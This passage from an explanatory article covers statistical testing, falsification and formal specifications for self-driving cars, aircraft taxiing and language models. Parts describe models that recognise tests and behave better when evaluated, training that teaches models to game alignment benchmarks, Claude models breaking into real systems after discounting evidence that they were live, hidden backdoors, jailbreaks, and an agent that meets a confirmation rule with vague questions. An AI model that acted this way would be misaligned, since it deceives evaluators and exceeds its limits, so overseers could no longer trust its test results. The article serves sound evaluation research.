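| AT53: third gear lasts at least 2.5 seconds | 10 in 15 | 67% | 84% to 100% |
| AT52: second gear lasts at least 2.5 seconds | 10 in 741 | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
| AT6b: at low engine speed, the car stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 in 4,722 | 0.2% | 3.4% to 19.7% |
| CCx: all gaps between five cars stay above 7.5 | 6 in about 8,400 | 0.07% | 0 to 0 |
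| AT1: the car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 in 15,000 | Below 0.02% | 0 to 0.056% |

Part-X's estimate is too low for AT52 and CCx and much too high for AT6b. If 3.4% of inputs violated AT6b, random sampling would need about 29 simulations on average to find a violation, but it needed 472. For AT53, the random sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

An interval based on the variation between runs measures how closely the runs agree, not how accurate they are. Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a mathematical function with two inputs and estimated a volume of 17.67%, with a standard error of less than 0.0001 points, but random sampling gave 17.03%. Part-X did better on the F-16 with a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, where it estimated 0.0687% and random sampling gave 0.0679%, but that problem has only three inputs. The speed limit depends on eight even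 in the fixed format, so a model fitted to at most 2,000 simulations may be much less accurate there.

Part-X also gives an interval of zero to zero for CC4, another requirement on the gap between cars, after finding no violations. But CRLFal found a violation of CC4 in eight of ten searches in the same format. A tester should therefore treat Part-X's interval as a rough estimate and check it with random tests.

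### What each kind of evidence supports

The bounds in this table are for 95% confidence.

| Evidence | What the tester must assume | What the tester may claim |
|---|---|---|
| *n* passes on inputs drawn evenly from the allowed range | The draws are independent and the verdicts are correct | The violation volume is below about 3/*n* |
| *n* passes on inputs drawn from actual use | As above, and the inputs represent future use | The failure probability in that use is below about 3/*n* |
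| Passes combined with a partly stated prior belief | Other evidence justifies the belief | At least the confidence given by the least favourable distribution |
| Passes that may depend on one another | The assessor's doubts about independence are realistic | A weaker bound, which may be far above 3/*n* |
| Few pieces of code reached by only one random test | New bugs appear only when tests reach new code | The next test is unlikely to reveal a bug |
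| A Part-X interval | The fitted models match the system | A rough estimate of the violation volume |
| A guided search that finds nothing | The search usually finds violations of this kind | A violation is less likely than before, but there is no bound on the volume |
| A guided search followed by *n* random passes | The new tests are independent of the search, and the system has not changed | The same bound as *n* random passes alone |
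| A proof that covers every allowed input | The proof is correct and its model matches the system | No violation exists |

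## Why is that inference weaker for learned systems?

A run of passes supports a bound only for the system that passed and for inputs like those it passed on. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that for targets such as less than one failure in a billion demands, engineers who build aircraft or reactors need more than tests. They also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what could make it dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, because a system's behaviour comes from training examples and its inner workings are opaque. The safety argument for a learned system therefore has to depend more on tests, although the assumptions behind them are often less reliable.

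### Inputs in use differ from test inputs

If test inputs are distributed differently from inputs in use, test results can still bound the failure probability in use, provided the size of the mismatch is known. If no input is more than *k* times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most *k* times the failure probability in testing. For example, if 30,000 passes give a bound of 0.01% and *k* is 10, the bound for use is 0.1%.

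For the car's speed limit, *k* could be very large. If one real trip in 1,000 begins with 20 seconds at full throttle, but only one random drive in 100 million comes close to that, *k* is about 100,000. Multiplying the 0.02% bound from the 15,000 random drives by 100,000 gives far more than 100%, so we can't infer anything from those drives about how often real drivers will break the limit. If users send inputs that the tests could never have included, there is no bound. This is likely with language models because, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out, users may find new uses for a model once they see what it can do.

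Some users also search for failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that very rare inputs can become much more common when people choose them deliberately, as with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Suppose ordinary users never cause a violation, but one query in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and attackers succeed 20% of the time. The overall violation rate is then 0.02%, twice the bound from 30,000 passes on ordinary queries. Attackers can also try again, and a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

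Testers can draw their inputs from recent real queries and add a guided search that imitates attackers, but a cleverer attacker might still find failures that these tests miss. Developers can also restrict a system to an *operational design domain*, a range of conditions like those they tested, such as dry motorways for a self-driving car. The car then has to detect when it is leaving the domain, and if it uses a neural network to do this, that network needs testing too.

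Another partial remedy is to assume that similar inputs give similar results. Suppose an engineer knew that changing every pedal setting by up to one unit could change the car's peak speed by at most 0.5. A drive that peaked at 110 would then rule out violations by any drive whose pedal settings were all within 20 units of its own. Even if every test had a margin that large, covering the ten-number box of pedal inputs would take about 1.6 million drives.

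The assumption that similar inputs produce similar outputs is harder to justify for neural networks. A tiny change to an image can change its class, and an engineer who estimates a network's sensitivity from samples may miss the places where it is greatest. With text, it is hard to say which inputs are close together, and a few stray spaces were enough to change GPT-4o's answer about glaciers.

### More simulation can't correct the simulator

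The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the share of cases in which the real system fails but the simulated one passes. More simulation can tighten the bound on the simulated failure rate but has no effect on that share. Three million passing simulated drives would put the simulated failure rate below one in a million. But if one case in 1,000 is a real failure that the simulator misses, the real failure rate is at least 0.1%.

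A team would need about 3,000 real drives without a hidden failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures affect fewer than one case in 1,000. Fremont and colleagues completed 23 runs in a day, including setup, so 3,000 would take about 130 days at that pace. If none of the 3,000 drives failed at all, those drives alone would also show that the real failure rate is below 0.1%, with the same confidence, and the simulations would add nothing to that bound.

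A simulated pass is more useful when an engineer knows the simulator's maximum error, because a run that passes by more than that error will also pass in reality. The margin may have to be very large. In one of the pedestrian tests, the simulated car passed with a margin of more than three metres, but the real car still came too close.

Testing agents with simulated customers and databases raises the same problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges on its Alignment Science Blog that simulated deployments never perfectly replicate real ones.

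### Retraining produces a different system

A programmer who changes one function can often work out which tests the change might affect. Retraining can change every weight in a network, which makes it much harder to tell which earlier results still hold. Suppose the old version passed a million random tests and the new one has passed 10,000. Without further assumptions, the upper bound on the new version's failure rate is 0.03%, the same as if nobody had tested the old one.

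An assessor may still have some reason to trust the new version. Salako and Zhao cite methods for carrying confidence over from an older system when there is evidence that the new one is an improvement. They also mention models in which software becomes more reliable with each repair, as long as repairs introduce no new bugs. This condition is difficult to check for a network, because training that corrects one behaviour may alter others.

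Developers can rerun a *regression suite*, a stored set of tests, after each change. Old counterexamples belong in it, since some took hundreds of simulations to find. But if developers also train the system on those counterexamples, passing them afterwards is weak evidence that the underlying fault is gone. According to Wu and Hilton, training a model on failures found by one search method generally gives it little protection against other methods. A better suite would also store the property and the generator, so that developers can test each new version on fresh inputs as well as old ones.

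### One in a million, a billion times

Suppose a language model breaks a rule on one query in a million. A test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of finding no violation. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, and a billion queries would produce about 1,000 violations. To show that a billion queries would produce fewer than one violation on average, testers would need to run about three billion queries without a violation.

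Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. Because a model's answers vary between runs, each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both produce only refusals in a test, although one has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the other one in a billion. Measuring this probability shows how close each query is to producing the behaviour, much as the robustness value shows how close a car came to its speed limit.

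The forecast extends the pattern among the worst queries in the test. Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10<sup>−6</sup> and the highest is 10<sup>−4</sup>. These are rough estimates for the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000, so a tenfold increase in queries moved the exponent from −6 to −4, a third of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent is about −2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries and −1.8 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although asking each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have produced it at all.

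In practice, the researchers use the ten highest probabilities. They convert each probability *p* to the score −ln(−ln *p*), which turns the pattern above into a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They then fit the line and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives some reason to expect a straight line for many distributions.

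They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts were probably wrong by a factor of thousands. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make the model look safer than it is.

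The method did better when the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated the behaviour. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the behaviour in more than half of the answers to it.

A deployment can also be risky without any especially bad query. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a violation, there is a 63% chance of at least one violation. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment shows the behaviour. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

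These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, but checking it at that scale would be too expensive. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, so their results don't show how well the method works for new uses or against attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

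### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the very small probability that an input drawn at random from an exactly specified distribution would make a language model produce a particular token. They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times per distribution, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

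The most successful approach was *importance sampling*, which draws inputs likely to trigger the output more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a model produces the token exactly when the prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million does. A tester could draw prompts so that one in ten contains the word. Hits are then 100,000 times as common as normal, so each counts as 1/100,000 of a hit. In 1,000 prompts, the tester would expect 100 hits, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million. However, if the method finds no inputs that trigger the output, it estimates zero, like a guided search that finds no violation.

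Their other main method can produce an estimate without finding such an input. It records the model's internal activations on random inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 records yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This calculation treats the two parts as independent, but Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that they often aren't, which mostly makes the estimates too high.

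Parulekar and Liu propose dividing the rare event into several more common steps. For the car, the chance that a random drive reaches 120 is the chance that it reaches 100, times the chance that a drive reaching 100 also reaches 110, times the chance that a drive reaching 110 also reaches 120. At each step, the program keeps the drives that got far enough and varies them to create more. They apply this to a model's activations, using how strongly the model favours the token in place of speed. In the one-layer and four-layer models, their estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations, and the two methods nearly tied in the two-layer model. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors looking for catastrophic risks may still prefer the method that overestimates.

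These methods are far from ready to test an agent. The experiments used models far smaller than current ones, and the "failure" was a single token. An agent may take dozens of steps before it deletes the wrong file, and nobody can write down the exact distribution of requests it will receive.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring a deployed system avoids several of these problems because it uses real inputs and the current version, and covers far more queries than any test. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and forecasting how much longer the system can run with low risk.

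Bloomfield and Rushby go further and recommend simpler, better-understood components that can step in when the learned one goes wrong. Agent-C's checks on tool calls are guards of this kind. A guard for a self-driving car is harder to build because it may need its own neural network to perceive the road.

A monitor's alarms are also hard to use when violations are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the 1,000 violations in a billion queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable answers. It will raise 990 correct alarms and about a million false ones. A second, more careful check could reduce the number of false alarms, but it might also discard some of the real violations.

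### When the model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and it recognises 99% of them. Only 1% of the passes are evidence about its behaviour in use, so 30,000 passes count as only about 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.01% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, no number of passes gives a bound.

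Developers and outside evaluators both treat this as a problem. Anthropic reports on its blog that in some runs the model showed signs of recognising an evaluation. Its researchers took their main case studies from runs in which the model didn't mention being tested, but they warn that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition. In March 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the model's recognition of tests may have weakened the results.

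Training can distort the results even if the model doesn't recognise a particular test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

A model can also treat a real situation as a test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. People disagreed about how much the incidents revealed about the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic had blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress,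 which it later walked back.

More realistic tests should help. Testers can start from real conversations and give an agent working copies of the tools it normally uses. They can also compare how often it breaks a rule in tests and in monitored use. If the rate is 1% both in tests and in similar real conversations, the agent probably isn't behaving much better when tested. For very rare violations, this comparison needs an enormous number of conversations.

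### How much were Anthropic's clean results worth?

The *Risk Report* (Anthropic, August 2026) argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that nobody has noticed. It bases this on alignment tests, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models. It argues separately that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

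METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had proved effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

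A clean result is weaker evidence when assessors doubt that the tests would detect a fault. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If the tests would reveal such a fault 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 44%. With tests that would reveal it 90% of the time, the chance would fall to 9%.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions. Their agreement rested mainly on the model's limited capabilities, so it gives little reassurance about a more capable model, even one that passes the same tests.

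## Are formal specifications worth writing if nothing is proved?

A formal specification takes time to write, and a search that finds no violation of it gives much weaker assurance than a proof would. Some AI researchers conclude that dangerous systems should come with proofs, or something close to them. Others doubt that anyone can prove the properties that matter. Their dispute is mainly about proof, but it is also relevant to what a specification is useful for without one.

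### Where testing falls on a scale of guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for proof. Its proposals have three parts: a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's output, and a verifier that checks that the predicted effects are acceptable. The paper ranks verifiers from 0, which gives no guarantee, to 10. The right-hand column of this table adds examples.

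| Level | What the verifier does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests | Trying a few prompts |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | A benchmark |
| 3 | Fills in a test template at random | Property-based testing with Hypothesis |
| 4 | Uses the system's responses to choose new tests | A search guided by the robustness value |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states | Coverage-guided testing of a neural network |
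| 6–7 | Would eventually cover every input if it ran forever | Gradient attacks restarted endlessly from random points |
| 8 | Also shows how much remains uncovered at any time | Branch and bound, stopped early |
| 9 | Gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct | A proof that no violation exists |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to check | A short proof by hand |

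Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee. The order of the lower levels is debatable. A guided search ranks a level above random tests, but when neither finds a violation, only the random tests bound the violation volume.

Their main argument against relying on tests is that testers can miss what users or attackers later find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model that is practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger. A self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely might not drive the next million safely, because people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

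### Three doubts about proof

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of Hypothesis, is sympathetic to formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much, and gave three reasons in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024).

The first is that nobody can usefully reason about a large model's weights. Even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools, and a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real program. Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the work on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees, but replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the proposals don't require a proof about the weights. The verifier would check what the model proposes to do, much as Agent-C checks an agent's tool calls.

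Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that even after proving something about a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Ammann answers that a model can be correct without being precise. Suppose the speed limit is 120, and the model predicts only that a car's top speed on a certain drive will be between 105 and 115. If that range is right, the car stays under the limit. But a model that predicted a range of 105 to 125 couldn't prove that the car stays under the limit. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build models of complex situations whose predictions are both correct and narrow enough to be useful.

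Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed machines that provably make only safe DNA. Hatfield-Dodds thought this would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list approved by a biosafety board. Following the list is much easier to prove, but the proof would show only that the machine does so. The board would still have to judge, without a proof, which sequences are safe.

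The third reason concerns plans to have AI write formally verified software, an idea Hatfield-Dodds likes but doesn't think can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Learned systems will still do some tasks better than explicit programs, and people will want to use them. A tool that only gives advice becomes an agent as soon as someone writes a loop that carries out the advice. Ammann argues that verified software would still make power grids and other infrastructure much harder for a hostile AI to attack. These positions are compatible, since secure infrastructure limits the damage a badly behaved agent can do but doesn't make the agent behave better.

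Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposals "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The cost of proof is a weaker objection than it was. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that proving most software correct used to cost more than the bugs it would have prevented, but that language models are getting good at writing proofs. Cheaper proofs make it more important to have the right specification, and testing can help check it. Sergey (2026) reports that property-based testing was better than symbolic methods at finding faults in Lean specifications written by language models.

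### Confidence from understanding the design

Bloomfield and Rushby also think that tests alone aren't enough, but they regard guaranteed safe AI as speculative. They argue that understanding a system's design makes each test worth more.

If assessors have examined a conventional system's design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, then after *n* hours without a failure they can expect another 10*n* failure-free hours. Without that knowledge of the design, there would be only an even chance of another *n* hours. So 10,000 hours of testing could justify a first year in which a few aircraft fly a total of 100,000 hours, and each year's experience could then justify the next year's flying. One critic points out that the earliest passengers bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this as long as the estimated risk is tolerable from the start.

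Because assessors can't study a neural network's design in this way, Bloomfield and Rushby rely on simpler components to guard the network. For example, if an unmanned aircraft is safe anywhere inside a block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave and take over the steering. The boundary has to be exact enough for a program to check, so this approach needs a formal specification even though nobody proves anything about the network.

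All sides of the dispute favour this kind of monitoring. Hatfield-Dodds called it an excellent idea, but added that it would be pointless if the system really came with a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful in that case, because a proof applies only while its world model matches reality, and a monitor can detect when it no longer does.

### When the world is too complex to model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs will soon protect anyone from the most serious AI threats. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the proof covered only bugs in the code, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Proving that a virus is harmless would be much harder. In 2022, a leading project simulated 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell,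 whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good model, nobody could measure a body or brain in enough detail to know its starting state.

Some critics of the post reply that stopping a machine from making known pathogens doesn't require simulating a whole body. Dickson's objection is stronger against a promise that an AI system will never cause harm than against a narrow requirement on one machine.

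The objection also applies to falsification when the search runs in a simulator. A simulator is a world model, and if it leaves out ice, no search will find crashes caused by ice. But a counterexample depends much less on the model than a proof does. For a proof to hold in reality, the model has to be right about every case the proof covers. A simulated crash is useful if the simulator is roughly right about that one drive, and engineers can check this by repeating the drive on a test track, as researchers did with the driving system Apollo.

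Testers often don't need a world model. They can run the actual language model or robot and observe what happens, without equations for its behaviour or a complete description of its surroundings. These tests cover only the situations the testers create.

Falsification does not avoid the difficulty of defining harm. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so it is unclear what a rule against misinformation should forbid. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept like "harm" is bound to be incomplete. A search for violations, like a proof, does not cover what the specification leaves out.

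Dickson also asks how the owner of a machine would know that a proof describes that particular machine. Clean test results have the same problem, because someone using a chatbot online can't tell whether the company tested the version that is answering. A counterexample avoids it, since anyone with access can send the prompt several times and see whether the model still breaks the rule.

### One runway rule, several uses

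Engineers can use a specification as a test oracle, but also to state what they want, monitor a running system, check new versions, and find weaknesses to correct in training. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, illustrates most of these uses. Its neural network estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image, and a conventional controller uses that estimate to steer the aircraft along a runway.

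Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) found this enough to test the system without knowing which images Boeing had trained it on. For tests that started up to 8 metres off the centreline, they gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there.

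In about 4,000 random simulations, TaxiNet met this requirement 55% of the time and left the runway 9% of the time. Plotting the robustness values against the test conditions showed that it did badly near a junction with another runway, in the early morning, and on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected that the aircraft's own shadow was causing the afternoon failures, and the fluctuations disappeared when they turned shadows off in the simulator. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position, and the aircraft then met the requirement in every failing case they retried, which showed that the fault was in the network rather than the controller.

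They then retrained the network on the same number of images, taken under a wide range of conditions, and success rose to 82%. A training set with extra images from the start of the runway and the junction raised it to 86%, though performance elsewhere on the runway got worse. Most of the gain therefore came from more varied training data rather than from concentrating on known failures.

Concentrating further training on failures could even make the network worse. The researchers took the network that succeeded 82% of the time and trained it further on 20% more images. Its success rate rose to 85% when the new images came from the full range of conditions, but fell to 73% when they all came from the junction. Checking the original requirement again under all the conditions revealed this drop, which testing only at the junction might have missed.

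### Traffic laws as tests and as a monitor

A specification written for testing can also control a system while it runs. *LawBreaker* (2022) translated Chinese traffic laws into a language based on STL and searched for simulated situations in which self-driving systems broke them. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) reused those formulas to correct Apollo's plans before the car carried them out.

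REDriver calculates the robustness value of the route Apollo is planning. If the value is at or below a chosen threshold, REDriver changes the part of the plan that most influences it, to move the plan away from a violation. In one example, with the lights about to turn red, it moves the car's planned position back by 7.7 metres to keep it farther from the junction. Falsification uses the same value to search for violations.

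The researchers tested REDriver at three junctions where Apollo was known to break traffic-light laws. With the best of 13 thresholds at each junction, the number of successful runs out of 100 rose from 40 to 99 at one, from 18 to 96 at another, and from 45 to 55 at the third, where heavy traffic sometimes triggered stop commands that REDriver could not override. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best thresholds from the same runs. With the highest threshold, REDriver intervened too readily and did worse than Apollo alone at the third junction.

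REDriver also assumes that the sensor data is accurate. If Apollo doesn't detect a pedestrian, REDriver has no reason to change the plan.

A larger concern is that a formula can require what the law only permits. Under the law, cars turning right at a red light "can pass" if they don't hinder anyone, but the formula requires such a car to start moving within two seconds if no one with priority is nearby. At the two junctions with the largest gains, Apollo's original fault was being too cautious to pass on green. The results show that REDriver made the car follow the formulas more closely, but not that it made the car safer. Reusing one specification for the tests and the monitor saves work, but a mistake in it affects both.

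### What specifications can cost

Researchers may spend too much effort on properties that are easy to formalise. Local robustness is popular partly because it has a simple definition, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that accurate perception is what matters. A network is locally robust even if it calls a pedestrian a lamp post in every slightly altered version of an image.

They also describe the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", so it never correctly predicted her path. A requirement on the car's distance from pedestrians would have covered this failure, but a property of single images would not. The distance requirement is just as easy to write for a simulator that records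 everyone's position.

A formal specification can also make weak evidence look strong. "The agent satisfied all 40 rules" sounds reassuring even if the rules are too weak or leave out the most serious failures. Publishing the rules helps, because outsiders can then look for omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues count public scrutiny among the benefits of guaranteed safe AI, but this benefit comes from the specification and doesn't require a proof.

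The risk grows when developers train a system on the specification they use to test it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system is optimised for it. For example, an agent trained to get confirmation before deleting files might learn to satisfy the rule by asking vague questions that users approve without reading.

TaxiNet has a milder version of this problem. The program that generated the first retraining images also generated the test conditions, so some of the rise from 55% to 82% may reflect a closer match between training and testing. All the tests used one runway in daylight, so the results don't show how well the new network would do at another airport. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some properties and test conditions out of training.
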